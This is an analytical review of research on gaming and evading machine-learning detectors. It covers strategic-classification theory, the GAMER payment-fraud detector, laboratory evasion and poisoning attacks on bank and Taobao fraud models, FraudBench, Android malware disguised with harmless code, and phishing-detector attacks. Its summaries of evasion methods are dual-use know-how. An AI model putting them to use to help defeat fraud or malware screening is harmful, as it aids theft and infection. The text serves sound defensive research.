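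Even for applicants, the basic model leaves out the possibility of real improvement. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues point out in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) that a course in managing money may make someone more likely to repay, whereas moving spending between credit cards does not. If the cheapest way to reach the threshold is a real improvement, the lender should leave the threshold at the true standard. In the example above, if $100 bought a point of real creditworthiness, the applicants between 40 and 50 would be good customers once they reached 50, and a threshold of 60 would turn them away.

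A thief with a stolen card can't become its rightful owner by trying harder, so the bank has no improvement to encourage. An applicant's effort goes toward one approval, but a fraudster can reuse a disguise that works. A disguise that costs $2,000 to develop loses money if it brings in only one $900 payment, but makes a profit by the third. Fraudsters can also skip some of the work by taking over accounts that other people have spent years building up.

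Honest cardholders rarely know the bank's threshold and don't change their payments to suit it. The social burden of a stricter fraud rule is therefore the honest payments it refuses (false positives), not money spent on gaming.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spammers on the Brazilian social network Apontador. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature. Removing a link, for example, is expensive when the link is the point of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and when the assumed costs contained errors, but they simulated the spammers' reactions with their model rather than observing them.

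### Does secrecy help?

Most banks prefer to keep their fraud rules secret. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence, since a rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from the decisions it produces, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer did.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, proved that keeping a classifier secret can increase the number of mistakes it makes. In their model, people arrive one at a time while the decision-maker keeps updating the rule. People can't see the current rule, but they know the earlier ones and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that came after it. Compared with publishing the current rule, secrecy can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In other cases the multiplier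 is the largest number of starting positions that can lead to the same disguise.

This happens because secrecy also deprives the decision-maker of information. Someone who sees the current rule and cannot pass it has no reason to change their features, so the decision-maker sees the real ones. Someone guessing from last year's rule may change their features and still be refused. The decision-maker then has false data about the people it refuses as well as those it accepts.

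University admissions fit this model quite well, because universities often publish past cut-offs. Fraud screening does not fit it well, because banks do not publish last year's rules and may wait weeks to find out whether a decision was right. The decision-maker in the model finds out at once. Shao and colleagues also assume that some available rule would make no mistakes and that the decision-maker never chooses at random. Their proof is a good argument against hiding a new rule from people who know the old ones, but it gives a bank little reason to publish its fraud thresholds. The Danish bank that kept its alert thresholds secret had no visible bunching of payments below them. We would expect this if secrecy worked, but also if few launderers used the bank.

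### Does randomness help?

A defender can also make decisions partly at random. Whether this helps depends on who sees the random choice. Suppose a lender picks one of ten kinds of document at random for each applicant and accepts only that kind. Honest applicants own all ten but may submit only one, and each forger can produce only one kind. If the lender announces its choice, honest applicants always pass and forgers pass one time in ten. If it keeps the choice secret, honest applicants have to guess, so they pass only one time in ten, the same as forgers.

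Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, proved a much more general result of this kind. They count the mistakes a decision-maker makes beyond those of the best fixed rule. If the draw stays hidden, these extra mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of people. If people see the draw before they respond, the decision-maker can make the average number of extra mistakes per person shrink towards zero as the number of people grows.

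The best fixed rule is a weak standard for judging fraud screening. If thieves can fake everything that honest customers can show, every fixed rule does badly, so a system that matches the best of them may still do badly. Forgers who could produce all ten documents, for example, would pass every time once the lender announced its choice.

Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, worked out how long announced randomness continues to help. They assume that some available rule makes no mistakes. Over *T* decisions, the worst-case number of mistakes for any method is then, ignoring constant factors, at least:

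*the smaller of √(T × L) and L × Δ*

Here *L* measures how varied the possible rules are, and Δ is the largest number of other positions anyone can move to. Methods without randomness already come close to *L* × Δ, so randomness can help substantially only while *T* is below about *L* × Δ². If *L* is 5 and Δ is 100, that limit is 50,000 decisions. After 2,000 decisions the two quantities are 100 and 500, so randomness could help a new system a great deal. A large payment company would pass 50,000 decisions within a day.

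One method occasionally accepts everybody. Nobody needs to fake anything in those rounds, so the decision-maker sees people's true features. A bank that did this would lose money to fraud in exchange for that information.

Hidden randomness can still be useful when there is a single feature. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies a rule that accepts people with a probability that depends on their score. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang summarise the result as showing that randomness can improve accuracy here, and that people do better not to fake under the best such rule. In the loan example, the lender could let the chance of acceptance rise steadily from 0% at a score of 45 to 100% at 55. Each faked point would raise the chance of a $1,000 loan by 10 percentage points, which is worth the $100 it costs to fake, so nobody would profit from faking.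 The lender would make about 25 mistakes, compared with 100 at a fixed threshold of 50. About half of those 25 would be good applicants refused by chance.

### A fraud detector that sometimes ignores features

In *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Tan, Zhao and colleagues use hidden randomness to detect payment fraud. Their system, GAMER, randomly ignores some features of each payment, so a fraudster who pays to fake a feature may gain nothing. They tested it on data from a large online payment company. Several of them work at the Chinese payments group Ant.

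They treat each feature as a separate game. The fraudster decides whether to fake the feature, which costs *C*, and the detector uses the feature with probability *p*. Let Δ*U* be the amount by which faking raises the fraudster's expected takings when the detector uses the feature. If the detector ignores the feature, faking gains nothing. The expected gain from faking is therefore *p* × Δ*U*, while the cost is always *C*. The fraudster breaks even when the two are equal, and since a probability cannot exceed 1:

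*p = min(1, C / ΔU)*

A detector does best when it uses a feature as often as it can without making the feature profitable to fake. Using it less often would throw away useful information without deterring any more faking. If a feature costs more to fake than an opponent could gain by faking it, the detector can safely use it every time.

Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a fraud worth $50 and a feature that costs $4 to fake. Without the feature, the detector misses 25% of frauds. With it, the detector misses 20.71% if the fraudster leaves the feature alone and 37.59% if the fraudster fakes it. The fraudster's expected profits are:

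| | Fraudster fakes the feature | Fraudster leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Detector ignores the feature | $8.50 | $12.50 |
| Detector uses the feature | $14.795 | $10.355 |

Adding back the $4 cost, faking raises the takings from $10.355 to $18.795 when the detector uses the feature, so Δ*U* is $8.44. The formula gives *p* = 4/8.44, or about 0.474. Tan and colleagues print 0.4515, which doesn't follow from their own table. The fraudster's side of the equilibrium comes from making the detector indifferent between using and ignoring the feature. If the fraudster fakes with probability *q*:

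*8.5q + 12.5(1 − q) = 14.795q + 10.355(1 − q)*

This gives *q* = 2.145/8.44, or about 25%, and an expected profit for the fraudster of about $11.48 (the published figures are 25.56% and $11.342). The fraudster would make $14.795 if the detector always used the feature and $12.50 if it never did.

GAMER contains two models. One uses all the features, and the other is trained to work with some of them missing at random. If the first model classifies a payment as fraudulent, the system blocks it. Otherwise the system compares the two models' scores. A gap larger than nearly all those in the training data suggests that someone has faked a feature, so the system uses the second model's result. This approach loses little accuracy on payments that nobody has tampered with.

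### GAMER on real payments

The payment company's records include a real surge in attacks that began on 1 January 2023. The company's loss rate doubled that month, and its risk department concluded that fraudsters had found flaws in the detection system and altered their transactions to exploit them. The records cover payments between businesses, about 110,000 a day, of which users reported 200 to 300 as fraudulent. Tan and colleagues trained GAMER on payments from October and November 2022 and tested it on payments from the next two months.

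The F1 score combines the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent with the share of frauds that the system flags. GAMER's daily F1 score was on average 67.5% higher than that of its own all-features model used alone. Over the whole test period, GAMER raised F1 from 0.550 to 0.683 with one type of model and from 0.534 to 0.666 with another, a gain of about 24% in each case. The average daily gain can be much higher than the overall gain if the comparison model did very badly on some days, as it did in January.

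A gain of 24% during a real attack is still substantial. However, the January fraudsters were responding to the company's old system, not to GAMER, so the test shows only that GAMER would have performed better against disguises designed for another detector. It can't show what the same people would have tried against GAMER or test deterrence.

The evidence for deterrence comes from prices and a brief description of deployment. Accounts about six months old sold for around $42, compared with about $21 for new ones, so faking account age cost a fraudster about $21. If an older account raised the expected takings by $50, the detector would use account age 42% of the time under the formula. Tan and colleagues report, from the company's statistics, that more than 60% of fraudsters gave up buying new accounts when the price went up.

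Tan and colleagues report that after deployment, the estimated cost to fraudsters rose by about 20% and daily attack attempts fell by 10–20%. These are the least well supported figures in the paper. They give no dates or comparison group and don't explain how they estimated the costs or counted attempts. They also state in their ethics statement that they ran the experiments in an isolated environment. If the count began near the January peak, attempts might have fallen anyway.

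### Doubts about GAMER's assumptions

The formula requires the cost of faking each feature. Tan and colleagues asked the company's security experts, who sorted 302 features into three groups and put the costs at $81, $72.25 and $42.25 for a fraud worth $100. Dividing these costs by $100 gives probabilities of 0.81, 0.72 and 0.42, but Tan and colleagues used the square roots, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65. These would be right if the gain from faking a feature were √(100 × *C*), as they assume in their simulations, but then a feature would be more rewarding to fake just because it costs more to fake. If the gain is $100, the cheapest features are well worth faking when the classifier uses them 65% of the time.

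Errors in the costs may not matter very much. In a simulation on public card data, Tan and colleagues distorted the costs by up to 300%, and F1 fell by only 6.5% on average. They also compared the probabilities calculated from the costs with a coin toss to decide whether to ignore each feature. Using the costs improved F1 over the coin toss by up to 16.4% on one dataset but by at most 1.7% on another, so on the second dataset most of the benefit came from ignoring features, whatever the probabilities.

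The assumption that features are independent is harder to defend. By the experts' figures, faking any three features would cost more than the whole fraud is worth. In practice, one purchase can fake several features, since an older account also comes with a history and past payments. Suppose a $21 purchase improves five features, and each adds $50 to the fraudster's gain when the detector uses it. A detector that treated the features separately would use each 42% of the time, so the fraudster would gain $105 on average for $21. To remove the profit, the detector would have to use each feature only about 8% of the time, which is little better than ignoring them. The spammer in Domingos's game, by contrast, looks for the cheapest combination of changes.

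Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. GAMER makes a new draw for every payment, so a payment that fails only when the detector uses one particular feature may pass on the next attempt. If the detector uses that feature with probability 0.474, a fraudster who submits the same payment three times has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. A bank could prevent this by remembering refusals, but the game doesn't include that option.

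Tan and colleagues treat the game as zero-sum, so the $4 that the fraudster spends on faking counts as a gain for the bank, though the bank never receives it. The bank's actual loss at the equilibrium is $12.50 per attempted fraud, the same as if it never used the feature. It can do better by using the feature slightly less than 47.4% of the time, so that faking always loses money. Its loss then falls to about $11.48, but only if fraudsters work out the bank's probabilities, believe them and stop faking.

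The game also leaves out honest customers. In the $50 example, the detector wrongly stops 21% of honest payments when it ignores the feature and 20.71% when it uses it. This small difference matters because the payment company handled about 440 honest payments for every reported fraud. At that ratio, if each false alarm costs more than about $11, the bank should use the feature every time, even though fraudsters will fake it.

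The game also leaves out other payment companies. Tan and colleagues report that, according to regulatory data, attackers moved to other platforms once the defended one became more expensive to attack. This benefits the company, but some or all of the 10–20% fall in attempts may reflect fraud that moved to other companies' customers.

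## Laboratory attacks on fraud detectors

In a laboratory attack, researchers take a trained fraud detector and some frauds that it catches, then search for disguises, which are changes that would make the detector approve those frauds. Game-theoretic models leave out this search and assume a cost for each disguise.

### How researchers build an attack

Researchers first decide which fields the attack may alter, for example only the amount and time of a payment from a hijacked bank account. If the bank's model is hidden, they train a substitute on similar data and attack that, hoping the same changes will also fool the bank's model. They then search for a change that brings the fraud score below the threshold. For a neural network, the gradient shows which changes lower the score. Models built from decision trees have no useful gradient, so the attack tries many changes and keeps those that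 lower the score.

To be useful to a fraudster, an altered record must get a low fraud score and also be feasible and profitable. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on tabular data, or records made up of separate fields. According to the review, a feasible record must leave unchanged the fields the attacker can't alter, contain only possible values, and keep related fields consistent. Cutting a €3,000 theft to €3 might fool the detector, but it would leave the thief with almost nothing.

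*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) explains that related fields are a particular problem in banking because the bank computes most of the features from past payments. If a customer has already sent €400 today and a fraudster sends €900, the day's total is €1,300. An attack that treats the payment and the day's total as independent may produce a €900 payment on a day with a total of €600, which is impossible. Carminati and colleagues therefore search among payments that somebody could make, and compute the features from those.

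### Fake purchases on Taobao

*Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the first attacks on a fraud detector in commercial use. The detector belonged to Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace where some sellers pay for fake purchases to push their products up the rankings. It was a neural network, and one group of its features counted how often the buyer had interacted with each product category in the past month, for example by adding an item to the basket.

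The attack could only add interactions. If *x* is the list of counts and δ the list of additions, it solved this problem:

*choose whole numbers δ ≥ 0, adding up to at most q, that make the fraud score of x + δ as low as possible*

Guo and colleagues trained the detector on three million transactions from 25 days and tested it on 300,000 from the next five, with about one fraud for every 30 honest purchases. They measured average precision, which summarises how well a detector ranks frauds above honest transactions. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.03, the share of frauds in the data. The detector scored 0.892 before the attack, 0.434 when the attack could add 20 interactions to each fraud and 0.238 when it could add 30. The lowest score, 0.205, came from a slightly different limit that allowed up to 36 additions if each went to a different category.

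About two thirds of the frauds came from buyers with no recorded interactions, compared with 4% of honest purchases. An empty history was therefore a strong sign of fraud that was easy to remove. With 20 added interactions, 85% of these frauds got past a detector that had previously caught them. For buyers with some history, 54% did, although 20 interactions is only about 5% of what those buyers had on average.

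Fraudulent sellers could probably make changes like these. Taobao's experts judged a sample of them feasible, and scripts already in circulation visited unrelated products to look more human. Finding the right changes would be harder. Guo and colleagues call their strongest search a black-box attack because it needs no knowledge of the network's design, but it needs the exact fraud score after every trial change, which a seller never sees. The fall to 0.2 therefore measures how fragile the detector was, and a seller working by trial and error would probably do worse.

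### Robbing a simulated bank with a substitute model

Carminati and colleagues gave their attacker much less. They had two sets of real, legitimate payments from one banking group, about 549,000 from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. Neither set contained fraud, so the researchers added synthetic frauds designed with the bank's experts. Their attacker has malware on the customer's device, has seen a month of the customer's payments and has somehow obtained the older dataset. The attacker trains a substitute detector on that dataset and sends only payments that the substitute approves.

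The simulated bank trained its detectors on the newer data and flagged the 1% of payments with the highest scores, about as many as its staff could inspect. Carminati and colleagues tried three plans for each victim: 20 payments of €2,500, ten of €10,000 or five of €15,000. They tested these plans against six detectors. These included random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. They also included an active-learning system, which combines an anomaly detector with a random forest trained on analysts' feedback, and Banksealer, which the real bank used.

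| Detector | Ordinary synthetic frauds caught | Attack payments that got through | Victims for whom the bank caught at least one payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning | 90% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer | 12% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

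The ranges cover the three plans. The weakest detectors were already bad at catching ordinary fraud (Banksealer missed 88% of undisguised frauds), so their failure here is limited evidence about adversarial attacks in particular.

The last two columns are consistent because each extra payment gives the bank another chance to catch the fraud. Against the random forest, 63% of the €2,500 payments got through, but the bank caught at least one payment for 93% of victims. The attacker sent about 12 payments per victim, and if each had an independent 63% chance of getting through, all 12 would succeed less than 1% of the time. Larger payments worked better against most detectors because fewer of them had to succeed.

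Partial knowledge of the bank's detector helped the attacker little. The neural network missed 85% to 89% of the attacker's payments when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 85% to 93% when the attacker knew which features it used. Only complete knowledge made a clear difference. An attacker with a copy of the detector could test every payment in advance and was never caught. But under the €15,000 plan, this attacker stole €7.7 million from the bank with the random forest, less than the €8.1 million stolen by the attacker who knew nothing, because the copy rejected about two thirds of the planned payments. The €8.1 million is too high because it includes every payment that got through, even from customers for whom the bank had caught another fraud, and a real bank would have frozen many of those accounts.

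### Do attacks transfer between models?

An attack through a substitute model works only if the substitute and the target make similar mistakes. Carminati and colleagues also applied standard gradient attacks directly to the computed features, ignoring whether a real payment could produce the altered values. The best of these attacks fooled a neural network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of the altered records also fooled a random forest trained on the same data.

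Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, found almost the opposite. Their attack on a logistic regression trained on the public set of 284,807 European card payments described earlier cut the share of frauds it caught from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 records that fooled the logistic regression, 34 (94%) also fooled a random forest.

The two experiments used different data and models, so neither gives a general rate of transfer. The 94% figure is the less convincing guide to real fraud. It rests on 36 records and comes from an attack that could shift every field by the same fixed amount. In the example that Fok and colleagues print, the payment amount falls by 2.2 and its time moves by 2.2 seconds, changes a thief could easily make. The other 28 fields also move by 2.2 each, but they are anonymised mixtures of the original data, which a thief can't set directly. Fok and colleagues did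 not check whether any payment would produce these values.

An attacker who relies on a substitute model can also be wrong about where the threshold is. Standard attack software, written for images, counts a score below 0.5 as success, but fraud detectors often use a much lower threshold because fraud is rare. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 German loan applications, treating rejected applications as frauds, and set its threshold at 0.192. Three standard attacks had a success rate of 0% because they stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5. With the true threshold, all three succeeded every time.

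Many of those successes relied on impossible values, such as a value between yes and no in a yes-or-no field. For one attack, 87% of the altered values were impossible. Cartella and colleagues added rules that rounded values to possible ones and blocked changes to fields such as the applicant's age. They also made the search avoid fields that a human reviewer would be likely to check. This reduced the number of such fields altered by one of the attacks from 592 to 214, while the success rate stayed at 100%.

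One application passed after a change to a single field, the status of the applicant's current account. Under this public dataset's codes, the applicant went from having a small balance to having no current account, which a lender that holds the account would notice.

### Poisoning a bank's model with successful frauds

A retrained model can learn to treat undetected frauds as normal. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a fraudster could exploit this. The attacker, who cannot directly alter the bank's data or labels, steals a modest amount, waits for the bank to retrain, and then steals more. The first theft also changes the customer's record, since the recipient is no longer new and the customer's average payment has gone up.

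Paladini and colleagues simulated two months of attacks on fraud detectors, targeting 30 customers at a time, using data from an Italian bank and a substitute detector trained on its older payments. The detectors were unusually strict, flagging between 4% and 9% of honest payments. They eventually caught a fraud against 53–91% of the victims, but often only after several payments had gone through. The average theft was between about €42,000 and €388,000, depending on the detector and the attacker's strategy. An attacker with complete knowledge took up to €1.03 million and was never caught.

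It is hard to tell how much of this was due to poisoning. The attacker planned to raise the amounts over time, so losses would have grown to some extent against any detector that missed the first payment. Paladini and colleagues compared weekly with fortnightly retraining and mostly found no substantial difference, but they did not test a detector that never retrained. They also assumed that a customer is protected only once the detector flags a fraud. Many real customers would notice money leaving their account well before two months, and their complaints would correct the labels.

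### FraudBench and the loan instalment

The studies so far handled feasibility in different ways, which makes their success rates hard to compare. In August 2026 Zeng and colleagues published *FraudBench*, which measured how much these differences matter by running the same attacks on the same models under three protocols. The unconstrained protocol let the attack produce any record. The filtered protocol ran the same attack, then discarded the invalid records. The constrained protocol repaired each record after every step of the attack, so that the search continued from a valid record. Zeng and colleagues ran this last protocol both with and without a limit on which fields the attacker could change.

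The experiments used four public datasets: the European card payments, the IEEE-CIS set of 590,540 online transactions, the Sparkov set of 1.3 million simulated card payments, and 1.3 million loans from the US lender Lending Club. The models were a neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averaged the scores of those two and a logistic regression. The main attack followed the neural network's gradient for ten steps and could change each feature by at most 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation for a numerical feature.

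The table gives the number of altered records that were valid and changed the neural network's prediction, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Filtered afterwards | Rules built into the attack | Rules built in, and only fields the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS transactions | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

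The European card data are missing because their anonymised fields have no rules to enforce. Filtering therefore changed nothing there.

The loan results depend mainly on one formula. If a customer borrows *P* at a monthly interest rate *r* for *t* months, the monthly instalment is:

*instalment = P × r(1 + r)ᵗ / [(1 + r)ᵗ − 1]*

A gradient attack changes each field of a loan record separately, so the fields almost never agree afterwards. For example, a loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. Suppose the attack lowers the loan to $9,500 and the instalment to $325. The correct instalment would be $315.54, so the filter rejects the record as inconsistent. In the constrained protocol, the attack replaces the $325 with $315.54 and continues. The corrected record often evades the model just as well.

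The model's average precision on the loans fell from 0.308 to 0.105 under the unconstrained attack and both constrained versions. This confirms that the model was equally easy to fool each time and that the filter had merely hidden it. Filtering is a much smaller problem for attacks that change less of the record. When Zeng and colleagues used a black-box attack based on random search, between 24% and 39% of the altered loan records were valid without any repair.

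Limiting the attacker to certain fields raised the number of valid changed predictions from 2,071 to 2,832. With only the instalment corrected, 22% of the altered records still broke some other rule, for example by giving a borrower more open accounts than accounts in total. The limit excluded credit-bureau records, which a borrower can't edit, and this kept the attack away from many of the fields where it had been making such mistakes. The total number of changed predictions, valid or not, stayed at about 2,830.

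On the IEEE-CIS data, the limit had the opposite effect. The model relied mostly on fields that Zeng and colleagues judged to be outside a fraudster's control, so valid successes fell from 93.7 to 4.3. Average precision fell from 0.433 to 0.412 under this attack. This is good news for a bank with a similar model, unless fraudsters get the right values in those fields by taking over old accounts.

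The choice of protocol can also change which model looks best. Against the random-search attack on IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranked first and XGBoost last in the unconstrained protocol, and filtering reversed the order. But filtering tends to favor the model that performs best without an attack. Under the gradient attack on the same data, every altered record was invalid, and the neural network's filtered score was 0.433, the same as before the attack.

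### What the loan result does not measure

Zeng and colleagues' figure of 2,832.3 counts all changed predictions rather than successful frauds. It includes good loans that the model now expects to fail, a change no fraudster would want. The Lending Club data also record whether borrowers repaid, and people default for many reasons besides dishonesty.

Some of the changes may be real improvements rather than gaming. Someone who borrows less may well be more likely to repay, so a model may be right to approve the smaller loan.

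The loan model was also weak even before the attack. A fifth of the borrowers defaulted, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.2, not far below the model's 0.308. Many loans were probably close to the threshold, where a small change is enough to flip the model's decision.

Zeng and colleagues split each dataset at random, so a model could learn from loans made after the ones it was tested on, which is impossible for a real lender. The Taobao study trained on earlier transactions and tested on later ones, and Carminati and colleagues trained their detectors on payments up to January and attacked them in February. Zeng and colleagues also used only a tenth of each dataset. By my arithmetic, the European card test would contain about ten frauds, which explains why its results varied so much between runs.

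The test is too easy on the models in one respect: the constrained attack can't change a category such as card type, whereas a real thief can use a different card. The attack can move each value by at most 0.1, and it then restores a valid category by choosing the option with the largest value. A card coded as 1 for Visa and 0 for Mastercard therefore always goes back to Visa.

### Which defences helped

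The most successful defence in these studies is adversarial training, which adds altered frauds to the training data with the correct label. Guo and colleagues used this rule, in which γ sets how much weight the altered version gets:

*loss for a fraud = (1 − γ) × loss on the original + γ × loss on the altered version*

Guo and colleagues' retrained detector kept an average precision of at least 0.859 under every attack they tried, and scored 0.89 on unaltered data, almost the same as before retraining. They trained it with a fast, fairly weak attack and tested it against stronger ones that could make more changes, so it had not just memorised one attack. All of the attacks added interactions, however. Taobao adopted the method in late 2018, but Guo and colleagues do not report how fraudsters responded.

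Zeng and colleagues also found that adversarial training helped when the attack stayed within the rules and the limit on fields. It raised the neural network's average precision under attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. But they tested the network only against the type and size of attack it had been trained on.

In the bank study, Paladini and colleagues gave their neural network standard adversarial training, which was designed for images, and average losses to an attacker with no knowledge of the bank rose by 13%. Anomaly detection didn't reliably help either, since the attacker's payments resembled the customer's own. They then built a version of adversarial training for banking. It takes real payments, keeps the amount and time, changes details such as the recipient and the internet connection, and labels the results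 as fraud. This reduced the same losses by 57% for the neural network and by 99% for XGBoost, but it achieved little for the active-learning system, where losses rose by 32% in one case.

The banking version also increased false positives by 13–83%, depending on the model. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest payments, that adds roughly 7 to 41 false alarms per thousand of them. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, the banking version reduced thefts by 18–84%, but the attacker still almost always succeeded.

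*FraudBench* tested a simple form of input validation that clipped extreme values to within three standard deviations of the average. This made no difference on the loan data and lowered average precision on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. The attack made only small changes, so clipping could undo little of it, and the extreme values that clipping alters may be useful signs of fraud. Checking that an instalment matches its loan, a different kind of validation, takes almost no effort but stops only careless attackers.

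Combining models gave no added protection. Under the constrained attack, the ensemble scored 0.030 on IEEE-CIS and 0.093 on Sparkov, far below the neural network alone. It did best on the European card data, but that dataset had too few frauds to conclude much.

### What the experiments leave out about real fraudsters

None of these studies observed a fraudster attacking a model. The researchers had data that criminals would struggle to get, and Carminati and colleagues name this difficulty as a serious obstacle to their own attack. They also trained their substitute model on data from the same bank whose detector they attacked. None of the studies tested whether data from one bank would help in attacking another bank's detector.

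Carminati and colleagues add that a 68% chance of detection would deter a fraudster who fears prosecution. This seems too optimistic, because flagging a payment does not identify the person behind it, and someone working from abroad through an accomplice's account may lose only the account.

The experiments also don't measure the effort a real attack would take. *FraudBench* limits how far each number in a record can change, but doesn't consider how much money or effort the change would take. It also counts a changed prediction on a $5 payment as much as one on a $5,000 payment. Real fraudsters may have easier options that no experiment here includes, such as persuading the customer to make the payment, which a model could approve even if it withstood every altered record.

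Cartella and colleagues at Sony ran the closest thing to a field test. They used a substitute model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a system in daily use. The system gave 35 of them lower risk scores than the originals and accepted six without human review. The success rate was therefore 13.6%, compared with 100% on the loan applications, though with so few attempts the true rate could be between about 6% and 27%. For security reasons, the researchers do not reveal what the system screened or what the six transactions were worth.

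## Laboratory attacks on malware and phishing detectors

Most malware and phishing detectors, like fraud detectors, take only a list of numbers as input. To evade detection, the attacker has to produce a real file or web page that yields the right numbers and still infects a computer or collects a password.

### From numbers back to a working program

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out this difficulty formally. A detector turns an object, such as an Android app, into a list of features *x*, one of which might be whether the app asks to read text messages. The possible lists make up the feature space, and the real apps make up the problem space. A feature-space attack looks for a change δ that makes the detector accept *x* + δ. This is nearly enough for an image, because the attacker can set each pixel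 directly, but there is usually no way to work backwards from a list of features to an app that has them.

Editing a program also changes features that the attacker did not mean to touch. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η:

*features of the altered app = x + δ + η*

Suppose a detector adds up points and blocks any app that scores above zero. A malicious app scores 2, and its author adds a component that scores −3 because it is common in harmless apps. If the component needs supporting code that adds 1.5 points, the app scores 0.5 and the detector still blocks it.

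Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that anyone designing a realistic attack has to specify. Some earlier attacks on Android detectors failed one or more of them.

| Condition | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Which changes can the attacker make automatically? | An attacker may be able to add code safely but not remove it |
| Preserved semantics | Does the altered object still do its job? | One earlier attack broke most of the apps it altered |
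| Plausibility | Would it look genuine to a person who inspected it? | Code that nobody would write by hand may alert an analyst |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Does the change survive automatic cleaning before the model sees it? | Another attack added permissions that no code used, which a defender could strip out |

Feature-space tests are still useful for ruling out attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an evasive app can exist only if some permitted change to the features would fool the detector, so a defender who can rule out every such change has also ruled out real attacks. But finding such a change does not show that anyone can build an app with those features.

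### Malware made from parts of harmless apps

Pierazzi and colleagues then built an attack designed to meet all four conditions, using about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. Their attacker knows everything about the detector and copies pieces of harmless apps into the malware as code that never runs. They attacked a well-known detector and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features.

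The attack succeeded every time against both detectors, excluding apps on which the editing software crashed. Most apps took less than 100 seconds to alter, and none took more than about 33 minutes. The hardened detector forced the attacker to change more features, but this added little work because one copied piece of code can change many features at once. Hardening also reduced the number of unaltered malicious apps detected in the test data, from 5,330 of 5,952 (90%) to 4,108 (69%).

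Both detectors examine an app without running it. Inactive code works well against such detectors, but it would probably do little against one that monitors the app's behavior. The researchers checked that the altered apps installed and started, but not that every malicious function still worked.

One possible defence is a detector whose score can only rise when someone adds features, so copying in harmless code would be useless. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a Windows study in which this design reduced detection by 13% on average and raised many false alarms. An attacker might also reverse the method by hiding a small piece of malware in a harmless app.

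### Cheap attacks on phishing detectors

Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) defended feature-space attacks against this criticism in *SpacePhish*. They pointed out that an attacker who can write to the detector's internal data, perhaps on a computer they have already broken into, can change the features directly, without a real page that produces them. But someone with that much access could probably change the detector's verdict too. Their argument about cost is more useful. Most phishing attempts fail, and a page stops being useful once it is blocklisted, so a phisher has little reason to spend much on disguising one.

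They built 18 phishing detectors from two datasets, three types of model and three sets of features (the page's address, its HTML code, or both). They tested each against 12 attacks in four families:

- The cheap attacks change the page itself. The attacker knows some of the features but never sees the detector's verdict.
- A second family also changes the page, but the attacker knows part of how the detector computes its features.
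- A third changes the features while the detector is computing them.
- The last changes them just before they reach the model, after any validity checks.

Each family had three versions, aimed at the address, the code or both. The researchers repeated the experiments 50 times on different random samples to test whether any drop in detection was larger than chance would explain.

The strongest low-effort attack lowered the detection rates of five of the six detectors that used all the features. On one dataset, the share of phishing pages caught by logistic regression fell from 86% to 36%, while the shares caught by a random forest and a neural network fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the other dataset, the neural network's loss was small but statistically significant, and the random forest showed no significant loss (*p* = 0.22). Apruzzese and colleagues call that random forest immune,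 which is a little too strong because the test could have missed a very small effect.

The paper's abstract reports damage of 3–10% from realistic attacks. That range matches the losses of a random forest that used only a page's code, but several other detectors lost more. Some disguises made pages easier to detect. On one dataset, a random forest that used only addresses caught 56% of the original pages and about 84% of the disguised ones, because the attacker had guessed wrongly about what would look innocent.

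A detector that ignores the address cannot be fooled by a change to it, but has less information to use. For the random forests, ignoring the address reduced detection of undisguised pages by 3% on one dataset and 5% on the other. Ignoring the code instead made almost no difference on one dataset and cut detection by about half on the other.

### When a small effect matters more than a large one

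Suppose a phisher puts up 10,000 pages and a detector catches 95% of them, so 500 get through. If the phisher spends a few minutes making a free change to every page and this lowers detection to 92%, 800 get through. A drop of three percentage points in detection therefore gives the phisher 60% more working pages.

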